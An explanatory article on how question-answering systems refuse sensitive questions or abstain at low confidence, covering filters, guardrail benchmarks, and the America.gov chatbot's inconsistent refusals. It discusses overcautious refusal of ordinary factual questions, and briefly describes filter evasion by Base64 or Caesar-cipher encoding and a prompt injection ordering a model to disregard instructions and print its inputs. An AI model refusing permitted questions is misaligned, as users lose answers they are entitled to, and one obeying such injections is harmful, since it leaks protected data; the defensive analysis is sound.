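# Question-answering systems that refuse sensitive questions and answer only with high confidence

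## Two reasons a question-answering system may decline

A question-answering system takes a question in ordinary language and returns an answer, which it finds in a set of documents or composes with a language model. Many systems try to answer every question. Others decline when the operator has ruled out that kind of question or when the answer is too likely to be wrong. A filter detects forbidden questions and sends them elsewhere, and the system withholds answers whose confidence score falls below a threshold.

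A benefits office might have an assistant on its website that drafts answers from the office's leaflets and staff manual. If a claimant asks by what date she must renew her housing benefit, the assistant should give her the date from the leaflet. If someone asks how much money can enter a claimant's bank account in a month before the office opens a fraud check, the assistant could answer correctly from the staff manual, but the office does not want it to. If a seasonal worker asks whether four months of fruit-picking abroad count towards his entitlement, the office has no objection to an answer, but the assistant may well get it wrong because the rules on work abroad are scattered over several chapters of the manual.

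The question about fraud checks is a *sensitive question*, meaning one that the operator has decided the system should not answer in the ordinary way, whether or not it could answer correctly. Researchers sometimes use the term more narrowly. *SQuARe* (2023), a dataset of sensitive questions and acceptable responses, starts from issues that tend to provoke disagreement, anger or upset, such as a request for an opinion on a divisive subject. Few people would find the fraud limit upsetting, but the office withholds it because publishing it would help people evade the check.

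### From question to reply

Each question goes first to the *filter*, which decides whether a question or a drafted answer is sensitive. The result determines the *routing*, which is where the system sends the question, whether to the answering model, a fixed reply, a person or another source. The fraud question goes to a fixed reply, which explains that the office does not give out details of its checks. This is a *sensitivity refusal*, and the answering model never receives the question.

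The other two questions reach the answering model, which drafts an answer to each. The system attaches a *confidence score* to each draft, a number meant to rise with the chance that the answer is correct. Suppose the renewal date scores 0.96 and the answer about work abroad 0.55. The system gives only answers that score at least 0.80, the *confidence threshold* the office has set. The seasonal worker therefore gets a *low-confidence refusal*, also called abstention, and perhaps an adviser's telephone number.

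The protection a threshold of 0.80 gives depends on *calibration*, the agreement between stated confidence and actual accuracy. In a well-calibrated system, answers given 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. If they are right only 60% of the time, the threshold lets through far more errors than you would expect from its value.

The renewal date must pass one more check before it goes to the user. The filter examines the draft as well as the question, because a harmless question can lead to a sensitive answer. For example, if a claimant asks how to report a change in income, the draft might quote the fraud limit from the manual.

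The two mechanisms correspond to two designs in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of models that can withhold a prediction. In one design, a separate component screens inputs before the predictor runs. An engineer can put it in front of any model, it avoids computing answers that nobody will use, and it makes the reason for a refusal easy to trace. But because it shares no information with the predictor, it cannot always use the predictor's known mistakes to decide what to reject. The other design uses the predictor's own output, often a confidence measure, and works only as well as that measure does. The benefits assistant combines the two designs. The parallel is imperfect because Hendrickx and colleagues treat rejection as a way to avoid wrong predictions, while the assistant's filter also stops answers that would have been right.

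### Six outcomes

A system can respond to an ordinary question in four ways: answer it correctly, answer it wrongly, refuse it when the answer would have been wrong, or refuse it when the answer would have been right. The last is a *false refusal*, which can happen because the filter misjudges an innocent question or because a correct draft gets a low confidence score.

For a sensitive question there are two possibilities, a refusal or a *leak*, in which the filter misses the question and the system answers it in the ordinary way. (If the filter misses it and the draft then happens to fall below the threshold, the user still gets a refusal, by luck.) With invented figures, a month of 1,000 questions at the benefits office might look like this:

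| Type of question | Outcome | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Answered correctly | 710 |
| Ordinary | Answered wrongly | 30 |
| Ordinary | Refused, answer would have been right (false refusal) | 100 |
| Ordinary | Refused, answer would have been wrong | 60 |
| Sensitive | Refused | 90 |
| Sensitive | Answered (leak) | 10 |

*Coverage*, the share of questions that the system answers, is 75% here, and the refusal rate is the remaining 25%. The *error rate among answers*, which the technical literature calls selective risk, is the share of given answers that are wrong. It is 30 in 750, or 4%, if all ten leaked answers were factually right. If the assistant had answered all 900 ordinary questions, it would have got 90 of them wrong, or 10%. Declining some of them prevented 60 of those errors but also withheld 100 correct answers. Whether the office should accept this trade-off depends on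 how the harm to a claimant who acts on a wrong answer compares with the trouble of a telephone call.

Leaks are awkward to include in an error rate. *Know Your Limits*, a survey of refusal in large language models by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), counts any answer to a question that the system should have refused as incorrect. By that definition, the assistant made 40 errors in 750 answers, or 5.3%. The survey's table of outcomes also has one cell for refusals of ordinary questions, where the table above has two. An operator reading the system's logs likewise sees only that the assistant refused. To learn whether the refusal was a loss, someone has to work out the right answer and compare it with the withheld draft.

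### Why confidence cannot stand in for permission

A confidence score estimates whether an answer is correct, not whether the operator permits it. The manual gives the fraud limit in one plain sentence, so an accurate score for that answer would be close to 1. If the office raised its threshold from 0.80 to 0.95, the assistant would refuse more questions about work abroad but would still give out the fraud limit whenever the filter missed the question. A more capable system makes this worse because the answers it leaks are more accurate. Wen and colleagues note a related difficulty with language models, which may struggle to refuse when they are confident they can give a helpful response.

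The filter cannot replace the threshold either. The question about fruit-picking is not sensitive, so no list of forbidden subjects would block it. Hendrickx and colleagues describe two reasons a system may be unable to answer a permitted question, ambiguity and novelty. An ambiguous question is one where the model cannot determine the right answer from the information it has, as when the seasonal worker does not say which country he worked in. More training data will not always help. A novel question is too unlike the training data, as when it concerns a benefit that the government introduced last week.

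*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) describes overestimation of competence as a general tendency of current models, so an operator has little reason to expect a model to notice such limits unaided, or to treat its willingness to answer as a sign that it can. The researchers asked models to choose, before attempting a question, between solving it themselves and handing it to a stronger system, then compared the choice with the results of five attempts at the question. Their main measure, macro F1, averages performance over the two choices, and a perfect score is 1. Four models of the Qwen3 family, without special training for the task, scored between 0.49 and 0.53 on mathematics and between 0.42 and 0.46 on science. Three of the four favoured one choice so heavily that the researchers could not compute a second measure. Two models of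 another family, OLMo2, scored 0.67 and 0.74 on mathematics and about 0.55 on science. All six models are small, with at most 14 billion parameters, and larger ones may judge themselves better.

The two kinds of refusal also need different fixes. If the office rewrites the chapters on work abroad, low-confidence refusals on that subject should become rarer. No improvement to the manual should affect the refusal of the fraud question, which ends only when the office changes its policy. An operator who logs both kinds as "refused" cannot tell which refusals indicate a gap in the documents.

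### A framework for both kinds of refusal

Wen and colleagues combine both reasons in one scheme. The system first scores the question alone on how answerable it is and how well it accords with human values. The model then drafts a response, and the system scores its confidence in the draft and the draft's fit with human values. Each score runs from 0 to 1, and the system refuses if any score falls below the minimum the designer has set for it. A high score cannot offset a low one, so an answer to the fraud question fails however high the system's confidence in the figure is.

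A question may also be unanswerable, which is a third reason to decline, beyond the two in the benefits example. It may be ambiguous or incomplete, lack the context needed for an answer, or ask for something nobody could know, such as the rate of housing benefit in ten years' time. An ideal confidence score would be low for all of these questions, so the operator could treat them as low-confidence refusals. But Wen and colleagues point out that answerability is hard to capture through a model's confidence, which is an argument for checking it separately. A separate check also lets the system ask for the missing detail when a question is merely incomplete.

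The human-values scores are similar to the filter but don't match it. They are meant to catch requests for the system's personal opinions, as well as questions and responses that may compromise safety, privacy or fairness. An operator's list of sensitive questions may include things that no general account of human values would pick out, and the fraud limit is probably one. Wen and colleagues use "abstention" for every refusal, including partial ones in which the system hedges and then answers anyway. The word is more useful when it means only a low-confidence refusal, because low-confidence refusals and refusals of sensitive questions have such different causes.

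Wen and colleagues call their workflow idealised. They report that most existing test sets examine only one part of it, either the question, the model's knowledge or human values, so there is little evidence on how the parts perform together.

### Early history

Refusing because of doubt is the older of the two ideas. In the 1950s C. K. Chow, of the Burroughs Corporation, studied machines that read numerals printed in magnetic ink on cheques and other business documents. Worn print and electrical noise could make one character resemble another. In a 1957 paper, reprinted in Agrawala's collection *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977), Chow gave the machine the option of rejecting a character when the data were ambiguous. He assigned a penalty to each possible outcome, usually making it much larger for a misreading than for a rejection. The penalty could also vary between misreadings, since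 reading a four as an asterisk might be less serious than reading it as a nine.

In the same paper, Chow derived the best rule for deciding when to reject. In a second paper, from 1970, Chow restated that rule and derived a general relation between the error rate and the rejection rate. Chow explained there that rejected patterns go to special handling, such as a rescan or a human inspector. Chow also observed, in a passage preserved in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, that rejections seldom reduce errors one for one, because some characters that the machine would have read correctly are also rejected, just as 100 correct answers were at the benefits office.

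The language of coverage and risk owes much to *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010). El-Yaniv and Wiener adopted the term "selective classification" for classification with a reject option; the same idea applied to predictions in general is called selective prediction. Earlier researchers had added reject options to many particular learning methods but had seldom studied the best attainable balance of coverage and risk. El-Yaniv and Wiener studied the simplest case, in which the data contain no noise and some perfect rule exists. A learner with a finite set of candidate rules can then guarantee that it makes no errors by answering only where every rule that fits its training examples gives the same answer. With enough examples, it will reject very little. However, for linear classifiers, a common type with infinitely many candidate rules,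 the only way to guarantee zero errors in the worst case is to answer nothing.

A system may decline a question because of its subject. A clear early example is Sounding Board, a social chatbot from the University of Washington that won the first Alexa Prize, Amazon's competition for chatbots that can converse on popular topics. *Building A User-Centric and Content-Driven Socialbot* (Fang, 2019) describes how the system sorted questions into four types. It sent factual questions to Evi, an Amazon question-answering service. For questions about itself, such as its favourite colour, it checked a store of prepared answers and then, if necessary, Evi. The developers wrote dialogue rules and general responses for greetings and other questions that depended on the state of the conversation. The system always deflected sensitive questions, which included questions on inappropriate topics and requests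 for financial or legal advice, such as which stock to buy.

The classifier behind this routing consisted mainly of regular expressions (hand-written text patterns), with some rules of thumb. Fang writes that, whatever the type of question, the system chose a ready-made deflection at random if it found no answer. Sounding Board thus declined for both reasons, although this fallback depended on whether the system found an answer, not on how likely the answer was to be right.

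The Alexa Prize rules came to require filtering of potentially sensitive remarks in twelve areas, including finance, law and medicine. For *CASPR* (2021), a later entrant, the developers compiled a long list of sensitive phrases but found that it blocked too many harmless remarks. They loosened the filter, in part by treating all factual questions as non-sensitive. That exemption may suit a chatbot built for small talk, but at the benefits office it would let the fraud question through. Filtering by the twelve official areas would serve the office no better, because one of them is disability.

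## Deciding which questions count as sensitive

Before anyone can build a filter, the operator has to decide which questions the system should not answer normally. The benefits office ruled out the fraud question to stop people evading its checks. Operators rule out other questions for different reasons, and the reason determines whether the system may still answer when it is confident.

### Grounds for calling a question sensitive

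A wrong answer to some questions can do grave harm. *Risk-graded Safety for Handling Medical Queries in Conversational AI* (Abercrombie and Rieser, 2022) repeats an example in which a chatbot tells a user that it is fine to mix Xanax, a sedative, with alcohol, a potentially disastrous combination. Legal questions carry similar dangers. A tenant could lose her home if an assistant gives her a deadline for contesting an eviction notice that is a week too late.

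Other questions have no neutral answer. One example in *SQuARe*, whose questions come from Korean news headlines, is which religion we should all believe in. Any direct reply takes a side and may suppress minority opinions or reinforce a bias against some group.

A question about the future may be impossible to answer yet. For example, *SQuARe* includes a question about whether to invest in Samsung, and a user who trusts a firm answer could lose money.

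Confidentiality covers the fraud limit, and would also cover whether a named neighbour claims housing benefit. The office knows the answer but should not give it to the person who asks.

The last ground is that the answer would embarrass the operator. Suppose a journalist asks the benefits assistant how many of the office's decisions a tribunal overturned last year. The figure is in the annual report and harms no claimant, but a manager might prefer the assistant not to mention it. An operator may be reluctant to state this ground and may file the question under another heading, such as politics.

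Of these grounds, only grave harm depends on the answer being wrong, so high confidence can justify answering only in that case. If the assistant's scores are well calibrated, the office could let it answer questions about eviction deadlines above a much stricter threshold than 0.80. A high score doesn't help with the other grounds, just as it didn't with the fraud limit. The manager wants to keep the tribunal figure quiet because it is accurate. The question about religion has no agreed right answer, so a high score may mean only that the model's training text favoured one view.

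Predictions are the closest to an exception, since a forecast can turn out wrong. But a good confidence score for a forecast of Samsung's share price should be modest because the evidence is weak, so a score of 0.95 would be suspect. Some questions about the future have knowable answers, such as the date of a claimant's next payment, and an operator should leave them out of the category.

Abercrombie and Rieser note that even a correct answer to a medical question may be undesirable, because it makes the system appear to be an expert on such a sensitive subject. Earlier researchers called this the "Imposter effect". Raising the confidence threshold does not resolve this concern, so an operator who shares it should record it as a separate reason for refusing.

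### Three published lists

*Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020) lists topics for a general-purpose chatbot at Facebook to avoid: politics, religion, drug use, medical advice, and sexual content together with relationships and dating. It gives two reasons. An opinion on a controversial matter can upset people who disagree, and incorrect information or unsound advice can be dangerous. The list doesn't separate topics by reason, so questions about a drug dose and about abortion law would get the same kind of stock reply, although better accuracy would help only with the drug dose.

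Xu and colleagues chose these topics partly because Reddit forums on each one provided data to train a classifier, so the absence of law and finance from the list doesn't mean those subjects are safe. The researchers say that other uses might need a wider list, and that sensitive topics change with world events.

The Alexa Prize rules, which the developers of *CASPR* had to follow, list these topics as sensitive: alcohol, disability, emergency, finance, law, medicine, politics, psychology, religion, sex, society and violence. These topics are broad, and "society" could cover almost any conversation about people. The developers' first phrase list frustrated users by stopping the chatbot from talking about James Bond, because "bond" is a financial term. So besides exempting factual questions, the developers exempted harmless phrases they found in recorded conversations, including "share" and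 "Chinese food". They also made the filter treat a name such as James Bond as a single unit.

*SQuARe* sorts questions by what they ask for instead of by subject. A *contentious* question asks for an opinion on a divisive issue. An *ethical* question asks for an opinion where a clear moral norm applies, such as whether to give up a seat on the bus to an elderly passenger. A *predictive* question asks what will happen. The researchers used a classifier to remove objective questions before human annotators saw the rest, so the dataset contains few factual questions.

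The table below applies the three definitions to five questions to show how their differences matter in practice. The answers follow the written rules, and the actual software might have behaved differently.

| Question | Xu and colleagues | *CASPR* | *SQuARe* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can I mix Xanax with alcohol? | Sensitive (medical advice) | Not sensitive (factual) | Left out (factual) |
| Should school meals be free of charge? | Sensitive (politics) | Sensitive (politics) | Sensitive (contentious) |
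| Should I invest in Samsung? | Not sensitive | Sensitive (finance) | Sensitive (predictive) |
| How much money can enter a claimant's account before a fraud check? | Not sensitive | Not sensitive (factual) | Left out (factual) |
| Who won the 2020 US presidential election? | Sensitive (politics) | Not sensitive (factual) | Left out (factual) |

All three agree only on school meals, which is clearly a matter of opinion. The factual rule in *CASPR* works well for politics, where it separates an election's result from opinions about it, but badly for medicine, where the most dangerous questions are often factual. An operator can borrow the headings for medicine or politics from a published list, but it has to write the categories for confidential information itself, because none of the lists would cover the fraud question.

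People also disagree about individual questions. For *SQuARe*, three crowd workers judged whether each question was sensitive, and the majority decided. Their agreement was 0.45 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The workers probably still agreed about most questions and split over a few borderline ones. The final labels mark 96% of the questions as sensitive, and when nearly every item gets the same label, a few disagreements lower alpha sharply. Sorting the sensitive questions into classes was harder, and for 13% of them no class got a majority. The researchers also warn that some of the issues may be specific to Korea.

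### Grading medical questions by severity

A yes-or-no list puts a sprained ankle and a heart attack in the same category. Abercrombie and Rieser instead propose grades, adapted from the World Economic Forum's 2020 scheme for medical chatbots. They grade the question by how serious the situation is and the reply by how far it goes towards treating the patient. The two grades together give a risk level from 0 to IV.

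| Seriousness of the question | No information | General information | Recommendations | Treatment or diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-serious | 0 | I | I | II |
| Serious | 0 | I | II | III |
| Critical | 0 | II | III | IV |

The operator then sets a maximum level. A general assistant limited to level I could recommend a next step for a minor rash but give only general information about a serious complaint. A specialist medical chatbot might go up to level II. This lets the operator specify what kind of reply it allows for each medical question instead of refusing them all.

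The lowest-scoring reply is not always the safest. Abercrombie and Rieser point out that developers may decide a system should give information in a critical situation, even though silence scores 0 and general information scores II. Someone describing the symptoms of a heart attack needs to be told to call an ambulance. An operator who adopts the grades should therefore set a minimum reply for emergencies as well as a maximum.

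Grading questions by seriousness is harder than checking them against a list. The researchers took 1,417 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice and 1,500 posts from elsewhere on Reddit. A nurse practitioner labelled them all, and crowd workers labelled a subset. The workers' combined labels agreed closely with the nurse's on whether a post was a medical question (alpha 0.86), but less closely on how serious the question was (alpha 0.58). The researchers conclude that grading needs professional expertise, but only one professional took part, so the study didn't measure how far two nurses would agree with each other.

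Software had even more trouble. A classifier built on the language model BERT found 97% of the medical questions but never labelled one serious or critical. Of the 90 test questions the nurse had put in those two grades, it labelled 89 non-serious and one non-medical. Its mistakes included a message from someone who felt about to faint at any moment, which the nurse had judged critical. Serious cases were rare in the training data, and BERT is far weaker than current models, so a newer classifier would probably do better. Still, the grades that matter most have the fewest examples to learn from, so an operator should have clinicians check performance on those grades separately.

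The same idea could work for legal questions. The benefits assistant might explain to anyone how an appeal works, but send claimants to an adviser if they have received a court summons.

### The America.gov case

Designers can also define a sensitive category too broadly, or change it without explanation. On 29 September 2026 the US government launched America.gov, a chatbot that uses Google's Gemini and the Grok models to answer questions from official federal sources. Katz (2026) reported that day, in *Trump’s New AI Website Says Biden Won 2020 Election*, that the chatbot correctly answered that Joe Biden won the 2020 presidential election, although President Trump has long claimed otherwise.

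The America.gov chatbot started replying that it could not answer "political questions" while Trump was still speaking at the launch event, according to ABC News' *Trump touts America.gov, but government-sourced AI answers undercut many statements* (2026), an Associated Press report. It gave the same reply when reporters asked whether Trump had been impeached or convicted of felony charges. *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (Legum, 2026) describes a question about grocery prices that the chatbot answered from official statistics in the morning and refused in the afternoon. By the evening it was answering such questions again.

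The next day, the chatbot answered some political questions and refused others. The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP, dates the change to a day after launch. AFP had received an answer about election fraud on 29 September, but on 30 September the chatbot replied, "I do not provide political commentary or analysis of past elections." It still corrected Trump's claim that inflation under Biden was the worst ever. In *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, Lotz (2026) reports that the chatbot refused to answer her at about 9:15 that morning. It also refused an editor in New Jersey, but told a colleague in Arkansas that Biden had won. Rewording the question sometimes changed the response. By the time Lotz's article came out later that day, she was getting the original answers again.

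Nobody outside the project has established why the chatbot stopped answering. Legum blames the administration and calls the chatbot "censored". Weissert (2026), in *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020*, repeats the Associated Press account for Fortune. The full headline states that the White House made the chatbot stop answering, but the article gives no evidence for that. AFP says it is unclear whether the administration changed any settings. The White House said only that it would keep updating the site to provide accurate information, and the agency that Lotz asked about the chatbot's guardrails did not immediately reply.

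Experts whom Lotz consulted offered several explanations. David Nesting, a former federal technology official, suggested that a factual question on a charged subject may be a borderline case of what the model treats as too political, so chance determines how the model handles it. Gemini and Grok may also handle such questions differently, and the site can reuse a stored answer for up to two hours. Rumman Chowdhury, who directs a foundation that evaluates AI systems, agreed that chance could be the cause, but added that the guardrails could be steering answers towards what the president or his party wants.

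Chance and stored answers explain the mixture on 30 September well, but they are a weaker explanation for the first day, when refusals appeared on several subjects within hours of the launch. A change in the chatbot's instructions seems the likelier cause of those refusals, though the evidence is a small number of tests by reporters. Even if the instructions did change, that would not show why. Someone may have wanted to spare the president embarrassment, or may have hastily written a rule against political commentary that blocked more than intended.

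Whatever the cause, the category was a poor one. When it refused Lotz's question, the chatbot described election results as political commentary, but they are public record, as are grocery prices and the outcome of an impeachment vote. A ban on opinions would have let the chatbot report all of these while still stopping it from judging whether Biden deserved to win. Because the chatbot refused one factual question that was awkward for the president but answered another, users could not work out the rule and were free to assume the worst.

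### Whether to avoid sensitive subjects or answer with care

Developers disagree about whether a system should decline or attempt a careful answer when the operator has defined the sensitive category well and a question clearly falls within it.

One reason to decline sensitive questions is that even careful answers are unreliable. Xu and colleagues argue that a chatbot willing to talk about anything is much more likely to use offensive language, especially when a user raises sensitive topics or tries to provoke it. A fixed reply is dull, but the operator's lawyers can read it once and know what every user will see, whereas a composed answer goes out under the operator's name without anyone having checked it.

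Experiments with *SQuARe* give this argument some support. Two models answered its questions under instructions to be acceptable and safe, and human raters judged 45.1% of the replies from HyperCLOVA, a Korean model, and 22.4% of those from GPT-3 to be unacceptable. When each model wrote eight replies and a classifier chose the best, the figures fell to 20.8% and 7.8%. Even with the better model, an operator receiving 1,000 such questions a month would publish about 78 unacceptable answers. Those models date from 2021 and 2022, and current ones would probably do better, but people would still disagree about what is acceptable. The annotators' agreement on that was only 0.30. They split three ways, for example, over a reply that favoured public spending in an economic downturn.

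Supporters of careful answers reply that declining also has drawbacks, mostly for people who asked in good faith. *SQuARe* adopts the standard that a response should be "harmless, but non-evasive", a phrase it takes from a 2022 paper by Bai and colleagues on Constitutional AI, a method of training models with feedback from AI. Stock lines such as "I cannot answer the question" fail that standard because they are less helpful. A good reply can respect different groups or opinions, follow a clear moral norm, decline to predict, give facts without a judgement, or avoid a definite answer without being completely evasive. For instance, if a user asks whether Lionel Messi is the greatest footballer in history, the model can give relevant information without taking a side by saying that he had won the most Ballon d'Or awards as of 2022.

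Even Xu and colleagues accept part of this, observing that a chatbot that is evasive on every turn is inoffensive but far from engaging. They doubt that safety and engagement must conflict.

The experiments do not show whether a careful answer is better than a refusal, because *SQuARe* includes non-evasiveness in its definition of an acceptable response. It did not test which of the two users prefer, or which leaves them better informed. Some of its model answers are close to polite refusals. For example, the suggested reply on free school meals says only that the issue is important and needs further discussion.

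Operators can resolve much of the disagreement by asking which ground for refusal applies. There is usually something true and useful to say about a contentious or predictive question, so a careful answer is the better default if tests show that the system can produce one reliably. Confidential information is different because even a hint about the fraud limit may be as damaging as the figure. For medical and legal questions, the grades above allow a response between a full answer and a refusal. Embarrassment is the weakest reason to refuse, particularly when the information is public, since users can find it elsewhere and will then wonder why the assistant withheld it.

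### Writing a category

An operator can use all this to write a short entry on each category for the people who build the filter. Each entry needs five things.

1. **Ground.** State why the question is sensitive in one sentence. If the sentence needs two unrelated reasons, as "medical advice and politics" would, split the category. Say whether a high confidence score can ever justify an answer, which it can only if the ground is harm from error.
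2. **Boundary cases.** List real questions that fall just inside the category and others that fall just outside it, including factual questions on the same subject. Ask three colleagues to sort them without conferring, and rewrite the definition wherever they disagree.
3. **Destination.** Say where the question goes, whether to a fixed reply, a person, another source, or the answering model with special instructions. Include what should happen in an emergency.
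4. **Owner.** Name one person who can change the category and who will explain it to users or the press. The owner should log every change with its date and reason, so that the office can account for any sudden shift in what the assistant refuses.
5. **Review date.** Set a date for rereading the entry, and name any event that should bring it forward. Abercrombie and Rieser give the example of Covid, which no medical dataset from before 2020 would have covered.

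Two completed entries for the benefits office might look like this:

| | Fraud checks | Party politics |
|---|---|---|
| Ground | Details would help people evade the checks; no confidence score justifies an answer | No neutral answer exists; no confidence score justifies an opinion |
| Just inside | "How much can I pay in before you look at my account?" | "Which party would treat claimants better?" |
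| Just outside | "What documents will you ask for if you check my claim?" | "Which party was in power when the housing benefit rules last changed?" |
| Destination | Fixed reply | Answering model, with instructions to give facts and no opinion |
| Owner | Head of the fraud team | Communications manager |
| Review date | 1 June 2027, or sooner if the checks change | 1 March 2027, or as soon as an election is called |

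## Building and placing the filter for sensitive questions

The entries for fraud checks and party politics specify what the filter has to catch. The builders still have to choose how the filter recognises a sensitive question, and whether it examines the question, the source documents or the drafted answer.

### Kinds of filter

The simplest filter searches for words or text patterns. For example, the benefits office could divert every question that contains "fraud" or "investigation". This rule runs almost instantly, and anyone can see why it diverted a question. But it misses "How much can I pay in before you look at my account?", which the office listed as just inside the category. It also gives the fixed reply to a woman who writes that someone has committed fraud by claiming benefits in her name.

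Word lists do no better on a system's own output. Xu and colleagues blocked a chatbot from producing any word on a list of offensive terms. A separate classifier judged 10.0% of its replies to Reddit conversations offensive without the list and 9.1% with it. A different list lowered the figure to 7.9%. The chatbot still produced offensive replies using only permitted words. Patterns are better suited to things with a fixed form, such as case numbers or project code names.

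A trained classifier learns from labelled examples instead. For the topics on their list, Xu and colleagues labelled each thread by the forum it came from, so a thread from a religious forum counted as religion. They paid pairs of people to discuss the topics and ran the classifier on the resulting 131 conversations. It caught 88.5% of the messages about politics and 86.7% of those about religion, but only 70.8% of those about medical advice and 32.1% of those about sex and relationships. The researchers suspected that the sexual forums they had trained on were not much like ordinary talk about dating. Classifiers have improved since that 2020 study, but they still depend on training examples that resemble what users write.

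A ready-made safety filter may miss most sensitive questions. In the same test, the researchers' classifier for offensive language flagged only 9.6% of the messages on sensitive topics, because most people discuss religion or medicine politely.

A filter for confidential subjects needs examples from people who know the business. For *Secure Multifaceted-RAG for Enterprise* (2025), Korean automotive engineers wrote training questions with the help of a language model and marked which were sensitive. They marked a question about why a door bracket had to move as sensitive, since the answer would reveal a weakness in the design, but not a question about the history of a public crash test. A filter that only matches patterns would have missed the bracket question, because it names no project and contains no suspicious word.

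A language model can also sort questions from written instructions, without training examples. It receives the question, the definition of each category and a list of destinations, and returns the name of one destination. The office could copy its entries, with their boundary cases, into the instructions almost unchanged, and could change a category by editing a sentence.

The definitions must suit the service, however. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a framework for testing applications built on language models, defines its legal category as text that "involves legal matters, such as rights, procedures, regulations, or disputes". Nearly every question to a benefits office fits that definition. Two of the framework's three political categories concern Singapore's affairs, and one of its examples is a request in colloquial Singaporean English for a summary of the day's session in Parliament.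 A filter tested only on standard English might not recognise that request.

Some language-model filters, usually called guardrails, reason about a question before they classify it. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) has the model develop the most plausible harmless reading of a prompt and the most plausible harmful one, then decide which the wording supports better. Writing out this reasoning is slow. In *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) trained a model to make the comparison internally, which made it about 19 times faster on single prompts with similar accuracy.

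Their results also show that a trained filter can do much worse on unfamiliar questions. Filters were rated by F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of unsafe prompts caught with the share of flags that were correct. The version trained on the WildGuardMix collection scored 88.9 on that collection's test prompts but 69.3 on ToxicChat, a set of messages from real users. An operator should therefore treat a published score only as a reason to test the filter on questions from its own users.

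Users can disguise a question to get it past a filter. *TRACE* (2026), a comparison of 18 guardrail models, found them vulnerable to prompts encoded in Base64 or a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter a fixed distance along the alphabet. A language model may decode and answer such a prompt even though the filter could not decode it.

An operator can combine two filters, using a simple one to decide the clear cases and a stronger one to decide the rest. *COGNIT-Guard* (Chen, 2026) combined a classifier based on word statistics with a small language model trained for the task. The pair wrongly flagged 2.5% of the legitimate test questions when the classifier sent 8% of all test questions to the language model, and none when it sent 34%. In live use, the combination was slower than the language model alone, taking about 42 milliseconds per question instead of 22, but it kept most of the traffic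 off specialised hardware.

### Harmless questions with alarming words

Filters that use language models can still block a harmless question because of a single word. For example, a filter that relies on the word "kill" will block a programmer who asks how to kill a process, which means to stop a program. On XSTest, a set of prompts written to provoke this mistake, the filter in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* wrongly flagged 4.8% of the harmless prompts.

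A filter is more likely to misjudge a harmless prompt that contains more alarming words. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports a test on harmless prompts with one, two or three words typical of prompt injection, an attack in which a user's text tries to override the system's instructions.

| Filter | One trigger word | Three trigger words |
|---|---|---|
| Granite | 1.77% | 10.62% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0% | 3.54% |
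| Llama Guard 4 | 0% | 2.65% |

The percentages are shares of harmless prompts wrongly flagged. Each group has 113 prompts, so the figure for Llama Guard 4 amounts to three prompts. Only the rise for Granite is large enough to be convincing by itself.

Filters wrongly flag more questions in fields where alarming words are part of the subject. Chen collected legitimate questions about law and compliance, such as whether posting radical slogans on foreign platforms is a crime under a particular article of Chinese law. Of 238 such questions, one language model without special training flagged 85 (35.7%) and another flagged 215 (90.3%). The word-statistics classifier, trained on examples from the same field, flagged only 14 (5.9%). After similar training, the first language model flagged one (0.42%). For an operator in a specialised field, a few thousand labelled examples may matter more than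 the size of the model.

That training also lowered the model's accuracy on a broader Chinese safety test from 60.3% to 56.8%, with the largest losses on everyday abuse. Chen then mixed 458 general examples into the training data, which raised accuracy on the broader test to 65.1% and left the false flags at 0.42%. A benefits office that trains a filter on questions about fraud should likewise include many questions about other topics.

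False-flag rates also vary greatly with the test. ShieldGemma, a family of filters from Google, flagged none of the harmless prompts with trigger words in *Safety Reconstructed*, but *TRACE* found that it blocked large amounts of safe content, an error it made far more often than missing unsafe content. Both findings can be true because harmless prompts differ in what makes them look harmful.

### Filtering the question, the documents or the answer

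A filter on the question uses the least compute, because a flagged question never reaches the answering model. But it cannot stop the model from revealing the fraud limit in response to a harmless question.

The office could prevent that by deleting the sentence that states the limit from the assistant's copy of the manual. This is easy to do and hard to get round, and it makes sense if nobody who uses the assistant should ever see the limit. Deletion is less attractive if staff use the same assistant, or if sensitive details appear throughout the text, as patients' names do in medical records.

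*SD-RAG* (Al Masoud, Arazzi and Nocera, 2026) tested a way to redact documents separately for each question. The system retrieves the relevant passages, and a separate model edits them according to written rules, such as "hide the names of doctors". This model never sees the user's question, so the user cannot give it instructions. The answering model receives only the edited version of the passages. The paper compared this with the common practice of giving one model the full passages, the rules and the question together.

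The privacy score is the share of relevant rules that an answer obeyed, and the completeness score measures how much of the permitted information it contained. Both run from 0 to 1.

| Method | Privacy | Privacy under attack | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules given to the answering model | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| Passages rephrased first | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Sensitive words masked first | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.60 |

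The attack was a prompt injection that told the model to disregard its instructions and print everything it had received. Masking held up well because it left little to print, but it also removed some harmless information, and each answer needed at least one extra call to a model. The tests used invented articles and two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Larger models would probably obey the rules more often, but withholding a passage prevents a model of any size from repeating it.

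Even so, redaction works on passages one at a time or in small batches, so it can miss secrets that appear only when someone combines several facts. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, give the example of an assistant that remembers earlier conversations. One conversation contains the date of an appointment, another contains a booking code, and a third contains a public directory entry that lists the code as a counselling programme at a named clinic. No single record is sensitive, but together they show that the user will attend counselling there on that date.

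The researchers invented 288 cases of this kind. They gave an assistant ordinary tasks that did not require the secret, with a short instruction not to volunteer private facts. Depending on which of six memory systems it used, the assistant disclosed the whole secret in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases.

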